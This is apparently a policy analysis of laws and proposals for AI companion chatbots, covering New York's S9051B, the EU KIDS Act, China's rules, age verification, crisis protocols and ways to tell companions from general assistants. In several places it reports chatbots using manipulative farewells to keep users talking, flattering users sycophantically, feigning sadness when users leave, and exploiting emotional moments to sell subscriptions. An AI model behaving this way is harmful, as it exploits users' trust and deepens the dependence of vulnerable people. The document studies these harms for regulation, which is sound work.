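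The European Commission is still collecting comments (*Commission seeks feedback on EU KIDS Act*), and the European Parliament and the Council would have to agree on a text. Even then, Article 14 would benefit adults only if providers failed to establish their age or chose to offer everyone the same product.

### Reminders that the chatbot is a machine

Reminders are supposed to weaken the illusion of a human relationship and give the user a chance to stop. Weakening the illusion mainly helps someone who is confused about what the chatbot is, which can happen during a delusion.

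New York's 2025 law requires a notice at the start and then every three hours of continued use. Sessions on companion platforms average only a few minutes, so most users will never see the second notice. Someone who opens the app for a few minutes 30 times a day may be quite dependent on it without ever triggering that notice.

China's version gives users more useful information. Providers must remind users of the time after more than two hours of continuous use, as 杨 (2026) reports in *New rules to reduce emotional dependency on AI*. A user who knows that her companion is software may still have lost track of time. If the provider detects signs of excessive dependence, it must also display an alert that the content comes from AI, although this assumes that the provider can recognise dependence.

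China also requires a service to stop as soon as the user asks to leave, and forbids providers from obstructing the exit by continuing the interaction. This responds to the manipulative farewells that De Freitas and colleagues studied. A regulator could check compliance as the researchers did, by repeatedly saying goodbye, without having to decide whether anyone was attached.

### Crisis protocols

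The case for crisis protocols is stronger. A person may tell a chatbot about suicidal thoughts that nobody else knows about, so the provider may be the only party able to respond. The case also doesn't depend on proving that the chatbot caused the crisis, because a user who was suicidal before downloading the app needs help just as much.

Most protocols start by detecting what the user has said and referring them to a helpline. The Raine case suggests that repeated referrals may not be enough. Laws in Colorado, Georgia and Oregon also require escalation when signs of crisis are repeated or severe. Tobey and colleagues report that Oregon providers must use clinical best practice to decide how to respond if a user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after seeing crisis resources.

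China's rules require intervention when a user is in extreme emotional distress. Zhang Jiyu, a law professor at Renmin University, told Xinhua that a system could offer supportive replies when the risk is general and alert designated contacts when it is serious. Alerting a parent or friend may help a user who ignores helpline numbers. But false alarms are common when the danger is rare, and a teenager who expects the chatbot to alert her parents may stop telling it anything.

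### Limits on simulated feeling

S9051B goes further than most laws by restricting how a chatbot can present itself. When talking with a minor, the chatbot must not suggest that it is human, alive or "experiences human emotions". It must not imply a personal relationship, offer personal opinions, make emotional appeals or flatter the user. The attorney general can prohibit other features that simulate companionship.

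The reasoning is that these features create the bond that keeps a child talking. State senator Kristen Gonzalez developed the bill with the state attorney general's office and Common Sense Media, according to the New York State Senate's *State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Introduces Bill*. Common Sense Media's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), a fact sheet on an earlier version, describes personification, emotional engagement and user data as ways of simulating companionship. Brinsa adds that the sponsor's memo describes chatbots that act sad when young users abandon them.

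Kirk and colleagues' trial of warm and cold chatbots gives this theory some support. But the trial changed the chatbot's whole manner, so it does not show how much a claim to have feelings contributes by itself. It also recruited only adults.

The limits also cover replies that many parents would welcome. The Future of Privacy Forum's example, which Brinsa repeats, is a chatbot telling a child "I'm proud of you for telling me that". This could count as encouragement or as prohibited flattery, and it arguably also implies that the chatbot has an emotion. A cautious company would remove it. Such caution can also deprive users of sympathy when they need it, as *FIGS* found with instructions to put accuracy first.

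The New York bill applies to features that produce such outputs "at any point" in an interaction, and it is unclear whether one stray reply would violate it. California's new law, SB 1119, generally requires reasonable measures against harmful behaviour, so a provider can defend itself by documenting its tests and safeguards. The New York bill has no comparable defence. This gives companies a stronger incentive to prevent bad replies, but also to stop offering minors any conversation that might turn personal.

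### What happens when a chatbot has to forget

The rules on memory limit attachment, but they can also remove a safeguard. Suppose a 15-year-old in Buffalo talks to a chatbot on Monday night. She says her best friend has dropped her, mentions a peanut allergy, and admits she has thought about killing herself. On Tuesday afternoon, she asks the chatbot about a chocolate bar. Later she writes that she is "tired of everything".

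With no limit on its memory, the chatbot could ask how things are going with the friend. She might feel that it knows her and come back to it on Wednesday instead of calling someone else. It could also warn her about the peanuts and recognise that "tired of everything" may be more serious than it sounds.

S9051B would stop most of this. It bars a chatbot from using information about a minor's health, well-being or personal matters if she provided it more than twelve hours ago "or in any previous user session". The chatbot could not ask about the friend, which is what the law intends. But it apparently could not take the allergy into account either, an example that Brinsa again takes from the Future of Privacy Forum. The memory clause has no exception for safety, so the chatbot would also have to assess "tired of everything" without Monday's disclosure.

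The twelve-hour limit allows less than it seems to, because the law also bans using earlier sessions, however recent. If the girl closed the app and reopened it ten minutes later, her previous messages might already be off limits. The law does not define a session, so companies will have to guess until the attorney general or a court clarifies the term.

The KIDS Act would handle the same conversation differently. Article 14 would stop chatbots from reusing information from a minor's earlier interactions by default, except where this is necessary for safety. The chatbot could therefore take into account the suicidal thoughts the girl mentioned on Monday, and probably the allergy. But the European rule is broader in that it covers any information from earlier interactions, so a tutoring chatbot might have to forget that the girl struggles with fractions, which New York's rule would probably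 let it remember.

The safety exception conflicts with one reason for the rule. Roeingh explains, citing the proposal's recitals, that persistent memory lets companies accumulate sensitive information about children. But a provider cannot later recognize that an earlier disclosure matters unless it has kept some record of it. A reasonable compromise would be to keep a short safety note that the chatbot can use to respond to danger but not to make small talk. S9051B restricts the use of information but not its storage, so a New York provider could keep such a note but might not be allowed to let the chatbot act on it.

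Forgetting may not offer much protection. Memory added little or nothing to the bond in the experiments by Kirk and colleagues and by Akbulut and colleagues, though it might matter more to a lonely teenager after a year. The European version is better because there is little evidence that forgetting weakens a bond, and forgetting would predictably remove a warning sign.

But keeping information is useful only if the company acts on it. In the Raine case, OpenAI's own system allegedly flagged the danger many times.

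S9051B also has no provision for easing existing users out of a relationship. On 1 January, a New York teenager's AI companion may suddenly stop remembering her or expressing affection. Replika users reacted badly to a similar overnight change in 2023. Giving existing users notice and support, as *Companion AI and Ethical Design* recommends, would cost little and would not weaken the law.

### One line, and a stricter one for children

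None of the rules in the table increases a provider's duties as the relationship deepens. The four-level scale in *Alignment Is Not Enough* could be used to do this. If a chatbot that sends a few friendly messages and one that poses as a spouse for years both meet a rule's definition, their providers usually have the same duties. Some duties vary with an individual user's condition during use, such as China's alerts about dependence and Oregon's extra help for users who remain suicidal, but they do not put the product itself in a higher tier.

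Age is the main reason for stricter treatment, which makes practical sense. A company can check a user's age at sign-up, however imperfectly, but nobody can tell in advance how attached that user will become. Legislators also find it easier to restrict what companies offer to children than what adults choose for themselves.

The evidence does not fit this division between children and adults very well. Adults in the trials also reported dependence, and some of the ChatGPT lawsuits are over adults' deaths. Protecting children before the evidence is complete is defensible, but in most American states it leaves dependent adults with little more than reminders and a crisis protocol.

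Rules for children also affect adults, because providers have to find out who is a child. Under S9051B, the restricted features are unlawful unless the operator has checked that the user is not a minor. Operators may accept a user's own statement of age only if the user claims to be under 18. LaCasse notes in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that providers must offer several ways to check age, including one that does not require government identification, and must delete the age data afterwards.

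The bill defines a covered minor as someone the operator actually knows to be a minor, yet it requires operators to check everyone's age. Business Council of New York State's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, which opposed an earlier version, called this contradictory. The requirement is clearly meant to stop companies from avoiding their duties by not asking. But it also means that an adult who wants an affectionate chatbot must prove her age, which is a real drawback if she values the privacy of those conversations.

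European critics make similar complaints about the KIDS Act. Agustín Reyna, director of BEUC, warned that age verification raises serious privacy concerns and is not a "silver bullet". Age checks can also be too weak. In BEUC's own tests, the checks on two of the three chatbots were easy to get round.

### Free speech

The First Amendment is probably the strongest legal threat to these laws in the United States. Tech:NYC, whose members include Google and Meta, argues that S9051B's vague language raises free-speech concerns and could force companies to restrict tutoring and coding tools. The Business Council adds that students from poorer households would lose most if AI tutors disappeared, because these students use them in place of private lessons. On 4 November 2026, a week after Hochul signed the bill, Brinsa described a lawsuit as only a possibility.

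American courts generally accept requirements to disclose plain facts more readily than limits on what someone may say, so a required notice that a chatbot is an AI should be fairly safe from legal challenge. A ban on flattery or personal opinions is more vulnerable because it depends on what is said. New York's limits on sexual content are closer to a Texas law requiring age checks on pornographic websites, which the Supreme Court upheld in 2025. Its limits on affection and opinion are closer to California's ban on selling violent video games to minors, which the Court struck down in 2011.

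Even that comparison assumes that a chatbot's output is protected speech, which the Garcia case left undecided. New York could also argue that S9051B regulates product design. The text supports this in part because it refers to "design features", but it defines most of them by what the chatbot says.

### Federal bills

Congress has been slower than the states. The U.S. Senate's *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2025* (2025), or GUARD Act, would ban AI companions for minors and require adult users to verify their age. In May 2026, a committee sent the full Senate a narrower version that limits the age checks to chatbots that simulate "a sustained interpersonal relationship or emotional interaction". News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026) reports that a second bipartisan bill, from July, would require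 parental safeguards and prohibit romantic interactions with children. Levy's *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026), from late October, described Congress as still doing little to regulate AI, while President Trump had warned states against regulating it themselves.

State legislatures have introduced nearly 100 chatbot safety bills. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, warns of a patchwork of laws that would complicate compliance without protecting children well, and prefers transparency, parental controls and safeguards against documented harms. McQue (2026), in *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country*, reports that companies are also trying to shape the definitions and want rules that exempt some of their key products.

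### The first withdrawals in China

The clearest early effect has been in China. Around the time the rules took effect, the major AI platforms Doubao, Qwen and Yuanbao announced they were suspending their AI agent features. The features let users create virtual romantic partners, recreations of dead relatives and chatbots based on particular characters, according to 杨. Users could choose an agent's personality, tone and field of expertise, and each agent kept its own conversation history.

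The companies could drop the customisable characters and keep the assistants that help with work and study, which the rules do not cover. Defining a class of AI by relationship apparently changed what large companies were willing to offer, at least for a time, although the reports do not establish that the rules were their only reason.

The suspension may also have removed useful products, such as agents for practising English or explaining tax forms. Users who had become attached lost a companion because of a company's decision, the kind of event that caused distress on Replika. A better test of the rules than the number of agents withdrawn would be whether these users then spent more time with other people or moved to a smaller app with weaker safeguards.

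## Can companions be told apart from general assistants?

A law that covers companion chatbots but exempts others needs a reliable way to tell them apart. It is easy to distinguish a companion like Replika from a bank's help bot. But most people who confide in a chatbot use a general assistant such as ChatGPT, and a test broad enough to cover that use usually covers a lot of ordinary use too.

### Virginia's two bills

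In 2026, Virginia legislators introduced two bills with different definitions of the chatbots they covered. HB 635 covered chatbots that simulate a lasting relationship, with a test much like the one in New York's 2025 law. SB 796 covered almost any chatbot that can hold an open-ended conversation, if its operator had at least 500,000 monthly users. ChatGPT would clearly meet SB 796's definition, but it would meet HB 635's only if its memory and follow-up questions amounted to a simulated relationship.

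Virginia's Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS) studied both bills and preferred a broad definition. Its report, *AI Chatbots* (2026), finds the distinction between companions and other chatbots "not meaningful" for policy. The report's best evidence is that only 5% of people who told AISI they used AI for emotional support used a chatbot marketed for companionship.

JCOTS also cites a British survey that *Intimate Functionality* (McStay, 2026) describes in more detail. Of 1,009 teenagers who had used an AI companion, 78% named ChatGPT. However, their main reason was to get advice, and only about 5% mentioned romance or sex. It is therefore unclear how many used ChatGPT as a companion in any strong sense, although just over half had confided something serious to an AI at least once.

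JCOTS also reports good evidence against its own conclusion. In a 2025 study, researchers posed as teenagers in crisis on 15 companion chatbots and 10 general ones. The general chatbots replied appropriately more than 80% of the time, compared with 22.2% for the companions. They also referred the user to a specific source of help in 73.3% of cases, while the companions did so in 11.1%.

JCOTS accepts that companions carry heightened risks but attributes the basic danger to the technology they share with general assistants. That is reasonable for attachment, which the crisis study did not measure. But the companion label was clearly informative about safeguards in 2025, so a regulator with few staff could sensibly inspect companion apps first.

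### How much ordinary use is personal?

Company data show how often people bring personal matters to an assistant, but the figure depends heavily on what counts as personal. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) classified a representative sample of consumer conversations up to July 2025. The United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT* gives some of the results by topic, and OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* gives them by intent. *15% of ChatGPT Chats Seek Life Advice, Internal OpenAI Document Reveals* (Faisal, 2026) reports a newer figure that *The New York Times* obtained from an OpenAI employee.

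Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) covers about 4.5 million conversations from April 2025. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) starts from a sample of one million conversations from March and April 2026.

| Assistant | What the study counted | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Messages about relationships and personal reflection | 1.9% | UNU |
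| ChatGPT | Messages involving games or role play | 0.4% | UNU |
| ChatGPT | Messages that express something, such as reflection or play, without asking for anything | 11% | OpenAI |
| ChatGPT | Conversations seeking life advice | About 15% | Faisal |
| Claude | Conversations that meet an emotional or psychological need | 2.9% | Anthropic |
| Claude | Companionship or role play | Under 0.5% | Anthropic |
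| Claude | Conversations seeking personal guidance | About 6% | Anthropic |

The 2026 Claude study counted anyone who asked what to do in their own life, including about jobs and money, so the two main Claude figures do not show that personal use doubled in a year. Only 12% of those conversations, or about 0.7% of the total, concerned relationships. For ChatGPT, nearly half of the conversations seeking life advice, or about 7% of all conversations, were about relationships or other interpersonal problems. Some of that tenfold gap may be real, because the two assistants attract different users, but it is impossible to know how much because the definitions differ.

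Conversations in which someone openly seeks a companion are rare by any of these measures. But more than a billion people now use ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), so even a small share could involve millions of people. Work's share of consumer requests to ChatGPT has also fallen, from 51.6% to 32.2%, according to Rijo's *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot* (2026).

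A general assistant can pose the same risks as a companion even when users don't treat it as a friend. Anthropic found that Claude was sycophantic in 25% of conversations about relationships, compared with 9% of all guidance conversations. A rule limited to companion apps would not cover those conversations.

### Bonds that begin by accident

Some people who become attached to an assistant were not looking for a companion. *My Boyfriend is AI* (Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,506 top-ranked posts from a Reddit forum for people with AI partners. It found that 10.2% of relationships had grown unintentionally out of practical use, while 6.5% began with a deliberate search for a companion. The remaining posts evidently did not make the origin clear, so the finding rests on about one post in six, of which roughly three in five described an unintentional start.

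OpenAI's systems appeared in 36.7% of cases, Character.AI in 2.6% and Replika in 1.6%. Replika's users have their own forum, which probably explains much of that gap. The percentages are also approximate, because an AI model classified the posts and a different model agreed with it only moderately.

Anthropic noticed something similar in Claude's longer conversations, where counselling or coaching occasionally turned into companionship. In *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) followed such changes over years. They obtained the chat histories of 300 regular ChatGPT users and had an AI model label each exchange by whether the user treated ChatGPT as an adviser, an assistant or a companion. The share of participants with at least one companion exchange a month rose from around 40% in May 2024 to nearly 70% by mid-2025.

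Companion exchanges made up 14.2% of the total, far more than one would expect from the companies' figures. One reason is that any social or empathetic exchange qualified, so friendly small talk could count. The researchers also found that the model's labels were only 72% accurate. Still, the trend is a problem for any law that classifies a product only at launch, because a person may use the same assistant for help with spreadsheets one year and as a confidant the next.

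### Declared purpose as the trigger

The simplest trigger for companion rules is what the company says its product is for. The UK government announced a plan along these lines in June 2026. According to the law firm CMS's *AI chatbots and child safety* (2026), the plan would bar under-18s from chatbots that primarily offer sexual or romantic role play. Mainstream assistants could stay open to teenagers but would have to check that a user was an adult before enabling sexually explicit features.

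Companies and regulators can apply such a rule before a product launches. But it misses the user who has fallen in love with ChatGPT. Critics of the British plan add that it may miss companion apps in which users create their own characters and become dependent without any romance. A wider rule for everything that companies call a companion would cover too much. It could include Flourish, the well-being app that produced no manipulative farewells in testing, if its maker described the app's friendly persona as a companion.

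A company could avoid the trigger by renaming its girlfriend app a storytelling game, but it would still have to reach people who want a companion, and regulators can read its advertisements. After Character.AI barred minors in October 2025, for example, smaller developers advertised on social media to the teenagers it had turned away. OpenAI doesn't need to advertise companionship, because some people who come to ChatGPT for homework or recipes end up talking to it for company.

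### Design features as the trigger

McStay would look at how a chatbot behaves instead of how its maker describes it. He chaired the group behind IEEE 7014.1-2026, a technical standard on emulated empathy, or the appearance of caring. He argues that every general assistant has this property if its developer tuned it to sound warm. He is probably right, and even a maths-tutoring chatbot that congratulates a child would have it, so emulated empathy is a poor way to tell companions from assistants.

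The features that JCOTS associates with emotional harm are also very broad. They include sycophancy, prolonging conversations, unpredictable rewards, humanlike presentation, heavy personalisation and making it hard to leave. JCOTS also lists hallucination, the tendency to state false information confidently, which no developer has eliminated from language models. If any one feature were enough, the trigger would cover nearly every chatbot. Requiring several of the narrower features together, such as a romantic persona, claims to have feelings and pleas for the user to stay, would cover many companion apps but exclude ChatGPT on its default settings.

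However, users can add a persona that the developer did not build in. Some members of the forum that Pataranutaporn and colleagues studied save a description of their companion's style, which one member calls its "voice DNA", and put it into ChatGPT's custom instructions to keep the same personality after updates. A rule about built-in personas would not cover these companions, and a ban on custom instructions would also affect people who just want shorter answers.

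The way a model talks can also change without the company announcing a new feature. Karnam and colleagues found humanlike language in about 30% of ChatGPT's messages in mid-2024 and around 60% by the end of their data, while users' tendency to treat it as human stayed fairly steady. Their measure counts first-person pronouns, so it partly reflects style rather than intimacy. But a regulator that checked features only at launch would have missed the change.

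Companion apps could also avoid regulation through exemptions. JCOTS suggests that lawmakers could exempt chatbots with built-in limits, such as a three-hour cap on continuous use. Sessions on companion platforms are usually so short that most companies could adopt that cap and lose almost nothing. JCOTS's other example is a chatbot that cannot use retained memory to resume a relationship. A companion app would lose much more under that limit, although memory added little to attachment in the trials.

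### Observed use as the trigger

A law could also classify products after release by how people use them. An assistant would then count as a companion once enough users treated it as one, whatever its maker intended. The result would depend on whether the threshold was a share of users or a number of people. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show heightened attachment, which amounts to 1.2 million people. Character.AI has about 20 million monthly users, so 6% of them would need to be attached to reach the same number. A threshold of 1% of users would therefore leave out ChatGPT, while a threshold of one million people would include it and might leave out every companion app.

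This trigger cannot work before launch, because a new product has no users to observe. It also misses companies that keep no records and models that people run on their own computers, and it gives anyone who wants to avoid the class a reason not to monitor how people use their product.

A test based on relational words would also catch people who aren't attached to an AI. A novelist may spend weeks writing love scenes with Claude. Anthropic found that some of the counselling conversations it studied came from people drafting clinical documents and assessment materials. *Me and My Bot* (Fabes, 2026) used search terms weighted towards relationships and attachment to collect 5,504 posts from eight Reddit communities about AI companions, yet only 45% of the posts concerned the writer's own relationship with a bot. Private chats differ from Reddit posts, but relational words are evidently a weak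 sign that the writer has a bond with an AI.

Companies also have a lot of freedom in choosing which conversations to count. Anthropic excluded conversations about creating content, and role play with fewer than four messages from the user. These choices were sensible for research, but if legal duties depended on the result, companies would have a motive to exclude as much as possible, and an auditor would find it hard to prove them wrong. In Anthropic's *Appendix to "How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship"* (2025), human reviewers and Claude agreed on the type of emotional conversation 84.3% of the time, so roughly one in six classifications could be disputed.

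### Ways to measure relational influence

A regulator might do better to measure a system's influence on its users more directly. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) is one starting point. It counts any AI system that provides companionship as a companion, whatever its designer intended. It examines four potentially harmful traits in detail: the relationship has no natural end, the company can withdraw the product, the chatbot acts anxious about the relationship, and it makes the user feel protective. It discusses fourteen others more briefly.

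Knox and colleagues connect each trait to possible causes, such as training a model to maximise engagement, and to possible harms, such as reduced autonomy. They illustrate one trait, the lack of an endpoint to the relationship, with a Replika user who worried about how the companion could "go on without me". Companies could give such relationships a gentler ending, as happened with some Tamagotchis, digital pets of the 1990s that grew up, found a partner and left without dying.

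Some of these traits distinguish companions from general assistants better than others. ChatGPT also has no natural endpoint, and OpenAI has withdrawn models that people loved. Anxiety and protectiveness depend on how the chatbot talks, so a tester could look for them by repeatedly saying goodbye, as De Freitas and colleagues did.

Benchmarks can do part of this automatically. INTIMA, which researchers at the AI company Hugging Face released in 2025, contains 368 prompts designed to bring out companion-like behaviour. A grader marks each reply as reinforcing companionship, maintaining a boundary or neutral. The original test covered four general-purpose models, including OpenAI's o3-mini and a version of Claude 4, and all four reinforced companionship much more often than they maintained boundaries. But a set of separate prompts cannot detect changes over several weeks, such as the weakening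 of Replika's safeguards in BEUC's test. A developer could also train a model to do well on the published prompts and change little else.

Hours of use are easy to record but hard to interpret, because a programmer may use ChatGPT all day and feel nothing for it. A regulator could send questionnaires about the bond itself to a random sample of users without reading anyone's messages. But existing questionnaires often don't match people's own accounts of relying on AI, and users might play down their attachment if they could lose the companion by answering honestly.

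None of these measures has a proven link to lasting harm. Kirk and colleagues showed that warmth increases attachment, but they did not show that it damages emotional health. Hours of use may predict dependence only because people already prone to dependence choose to spend more time with these systems.

INTIMA grades replies and does not follow users, so it doesn't show whether a high score means more dependence. Knox and colleagues describe their causal links as hypotheses, but they suggest a useful comparison between a companion and a more responsibly designed version of it. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people to one or the other. Until someone runs such trials for longer than a month, a regulator could justify using warmth to predict attachment, but not to predict who will end up worse off.

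### A detector at ChatGPT's scale

SB 796 would have required companies to identify users who were becoming emotionally dependent and to take steps to reduce the risk. Identifying these users is difficult on a general assistant, even with a good detector, because so few of its users are dependent.

Suppose 0.15% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users are emotionally reliant on it, and a detector catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. These error rates are illustrative.

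| | People | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotionally reliant | 1.2 million | 1.08 million | 0.12 million |
| Everyone else | 798.8 million | About 8 million | About 790.8 million |

The detector flags about 9.07 million people, and only 12% of them are reliant. With a billion users, the counts would be larger but the percentage would be the same. For at least half the flags to be right, the detector could wrongly flag no more than about 0.14% of the users who aren't reliant.

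The same detector would do much better on a companion app. If 10% of an app's 20 million users were reliant (again, only an illustration), the detector would correctly flag 1.8 million people and wrongly flag 180,000, so about 91% of its flags would be right. Observed use is therefore a less reliable trigger for general assistants, which the other triggers miss, than for companion apps, which a regulator could already have identified from their advertising.

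A regulator that only wanted to classify the product might try to ignore individual errors and estimate the overall rate. The detector flags 1.13% of users, so the raw figure is more than seven times too high. The standard correction is:

estimated rate = (share flagged − false-flag rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-flag rate)

With the right error rates, this gives 0.15%. But if the regulator believed the false-flag rate was 1.1% when it was 1%, it would estimate that only 0.04% of users were reliant. If it believed the rate was 0.9%, it would get 0.26%. An error of a tenth of a percentage point could therefore determine whether ChatGPT fell into a class that began at 0.1% of users.

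A second check on the people flagged could help if it made different mistakes from the detector. If a short questionnaire correctly confirmed 90% of the reliant users and wrongly confirmed 10% of the others, about 55% of the people it confirmed would be reliant. Running the original detector again the following week would help much less, because the novelist would probably still be writing love scenes and be flagged again.

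The accuracy a law needs depends on what happens to the people it flags. An unnecessary suggestion to take a break would do little harm, even if eight million people received it. If the company instead alerted a relative or cut off access after the first check, about seven in eight of the people affected would not have been reliant on ChatGPT.

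## How would a risk class based on relationships work, and what speaks against it?

Wrongly classing a chatbot as relational does little harm if the provider only has to send reminders, but a great deal if it has to take the product off the market. Published proposals range from one requirement to the other. Most of them would shift some of the burden of proof from users to companies. English courts already do this in a limited way when one person gains influence over another through trust.

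### A new entry in the AI Act

The shortest amendment would add one line to Annex III, the AI Act's list of high-risk uses. In *Deathly Chatbots Under the AI Act*, Saar proposes a category for interactive AI designed to "significantly influence" how users feel or judge things. The provider of a companion app would then have much the same duties as the maker of software that ranks job applicants, including risk management, human oversight and monitoring. Saar prefers this to a ban because the harm depends on context and may develop only after long use.

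However, Saar's wording does not require a relationship. It could cover a meditation app, which is meant to change its users' emotional state, and a skin-lesion classifier, which is meant to influence a doctor's judgement. OpenAI, meanwhile, could argue that it did not design ChatGPT to influence anyone's emotions. *Playing Games with My Heart* would instead list services with significant "relationship-forming potential". That wording excludes the classifier and depends less on the company's intent, but somebody would still have to decide how much potential is significant.

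Human oversight would also be hard to arrange. In the Therabot trial, staff monitored the conversations of about a hundred users. Character.AI has millions of users, and many would object to a stranger reading their messages, so its overseers would have to rely heavily on automated flags. The Commission also probably could not add the entry on its own, because companionship fits none of the annex's eight areas.

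### Duties that grow with the bond

*Alignment Is Not Enough*, by Faezeh Pasandi and Hannah Pasandi, attaches different duties to each level of its relational scale.

| Tier | Typical system | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| 0: tool use | Search engine | Ordinary product safety, consumer and privacy law |
| 1: instrumental relation | Recommendation algorithm, code assistant | Explain how the system adapts to users and let them control it |
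| 2: affective relation | Chatbot with memory that mirrors emotions | Assess relational impact before launch, disclose emotional design, limit the pursuit of attachment, monitor dependence |
| 3: deep relational bond | Replika, Character.AI | Tier 2 duties, plus support before personality changes, clinical oversight and extra protection for vulnerable users |

The impact assessment would resemble the environmental studies that developers carry out before large construction projects. A sample assessment of Replika, as it was before February 2023, also takes into account its rewards for frequent use and its humanlike presentation, and puts it in Tier 3. That tier would have required Luka to warn and support users before removing erotic role play. The case for this duty is fairly strong, because the distress that followed is well documented.

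But the paper is mainly about the moral standing of AI, meaning whether people could owe anything to the system itself. It proposes to answer that by looking at relationships, without first settling whether any AI is conscious. The Tier 3 duties therefore rest partly on the precautionary argument that wrongly denying moral standing to a conscious being would be worse than wrongly granting it. Such precaution can conflict with protecting users. A company that discovers a persona is reinforcing people's delusions ought to change it quickly, even if the persona might have some moral claim to continue. A regulator could borrow the tiers, but would have to justify each duty by what it does for users.

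The paper acknowledges that the boundary between Tiers 1 and 2 is not crisp and that nobody has validated a way to measure it. This is a serious gap because a general assistant can fall into either tier, depending on whether someone uses it as a code assistant or a confidant. The paper's example is LaMDA, an experimental Google chatbot that an engineer came to believe was sentient after months of conversation. The paper places LaMDA in Tier 2 partly because of how intensively he used it, which a regulator could not have known before launch.

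### Approval and recall

*From Bans to Recalls* (Bernstein, 2026), a Brookings Institution policy brief, proposes treating AI companions as a public health problem and regulating them based on their health effects, regardless of what their makers intended. Before launch, a company would have to show that its product stays within guardrails, does not foster excessive use and does not displace human relationships. After launch, it would have to report harms and changes in use, and an agency could order a recall.

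A chatbot company could carry out a recall by disabling a harmful feature remotely, without deleting the app, just as carmakers already fix some defects through software updates. Most recalls of cars and medical devices are voluntary because, according to Bernstein, manufacturers know that an agency could force them. She also regards laws that keep AI companions away from minors as recalls, because a company can return to the market with a safer design.

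The requirement about human relationships would be the hardest to meet. If an app had no effect on loneliness, its maker would need about 1,570 people in each group of a trial to have an 80% chance of ruling out an effect as large as the 0.10 standard deviations that Zhao and colleagues found when people gave up AI assistants. Character.AI could easily recruit that many, but a start-up might not be able to. A trial of a few weeks would also miss displacement that takes a year.

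A recall can itself hurt people. Luka's removal of erotic role play resembled a recall by software update, and users reacted with grief and anger. Bernstein acknowledges this kind of distress and sees it as a reason to act before more people become attached. But acting early wouldn't help people who are already attached. They would need the notice and support that *Alignment Is Not Enough* proposes.

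Bernstein writes that her approach does not require expanding the FDA's authority. But she notes that no agency can currently order a recall of AI companions, and she leaves open whether the FDA, the FTC or a new body should have that power. Congress would probably have to create the power, since the FDA's existing powers over devices depend on intended use.

### Safety ratings

In *Who profits when AI earns your trust?*, a paper for the European Policy Centre, Goutbeek (2026) proposes independent chatbot ratings modelled on Euro NCAP, which has crash-tested new cars and published the results since 1997. Testers would use chatbots as customers do and score how each chatbot responds to a crisis, how sycophantic it is, whether it manipulates users, and whether its safeguards weaken in long conversations or in less widely spoken languages. Providers would have to make the results available to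 consumers and could not obstruct the testing.

Euro NCAP cannot ban cars, but when it gave the Rover 100 one star in 1997, demand collapsed and the manufacturer stopped making it. Goutbeek cites research in which the proportion of serious injuries was 23% lower in five-star cars than in two-star cars.

Ratings may work less well for companion chatbots than for cars. Car buyers want to survive a crash, but chatbot users often prefer the sycophantic version, so a poor score for flattery might not deter them. Parents and schools would be more likely to act on such a score. No companion benchmark has a proven link to lasting harm, so a five-star chatbot could be no safer than a two-star one. The main advantage of ratings is that testers could put ChatGPT and Replika on the same scale without deciding whether either is a companion.

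Goutbeek would also restrict advertising in products that people use for emotional support, after OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would put ads in the free version of ChatGPT. He argues that subscriptions give companies better incentives, since every message uses computing power they have to pay for. This is only partly convincing, because BEUC found that Replika used emotional moments to sell its subscriptions.

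### An open-ended duty of care

*Regulating Artificial Intimacy* (Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello, 2026) argues that providers of companion chatbots, including systems such as ChatGPT, should have a general duty to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm and to act in users' best interests. The authors consider Australia's code the most balanced of the approaches they compare, though Ciriello has an honorary advisory role with the Australian regulator. But they argue that even this code is a set of separate obligations that doesn't address the underlying problem of the power a company gains over people who rely on its product for intimacy.

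The duty would apply on top of specific rules. A company that had sent every required reminder could still be in breach if it ignored signs that its chatbot was isolating people. Companies would want to know in advance what the duty required. Fraser and colleagues describe how the UK set out to impose a broad duty of care on online platforms but, under similar pressure, ended up with fairly specific rules that protect any company that follows them.

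They don't want companion providers to have that protection, and suggest that established legal ideas such as reasonableness could limit the duty. They leave a full account of how it would work to later research. Until then, a small developer would struggle to tell whether, for example, an affectionate good-night message breaches the duty.

### How courts grade trust between people

English judges have worked with a similarly vague concept for two centuries. Under the doctrine of undue influence, a court can undo a gift or contract if one person obtained it by abusing influence over another. The leading case is *Royal Bank of Scotland v. Etridge (AP)* (2001), in which the House of Lords decided eight appeals about wives who had used their share of the family home to secure their husbands' debts. Courts still use the doctrine. *Undue Influence* (Hill, 2025) lists the main cases, including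 a UK Supreme Court decision from June 2025.

Lord Nicholls, who gave the main judgment in *Etridge*, explained that the court asks whether one person placed enough trust and confidence in the other, and does not simply ask what type of relationship they had. A bank does not normally have this kind of influence over a customer, but exceptionally it may. Reliance, dependence and vulnerability can also count. The burden of proof then works as follows:

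1. The person who alleges undue influence starts with the burden of proving it.
2. She shows that she placed trust and confidence in the other person, or that this person had gained ascendancy over her.
3. She shows that the transaction calls for an explanation, because ordinary motives such as friendship or charity do not readily account for it.
4. The court can then infer undue influence unless the other person produces evidence against it.

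Maitland Chambers' *Kenneth Hart & Ors v Susan Burbidge & Ors* (2013) summarises a case that followed this pattern. A mother had come to depend on her daughter for help with her finances, and before dying she made several transactions that needed explaining. The judge found no evidence of coercion, but the burden still shifted to the daughter.

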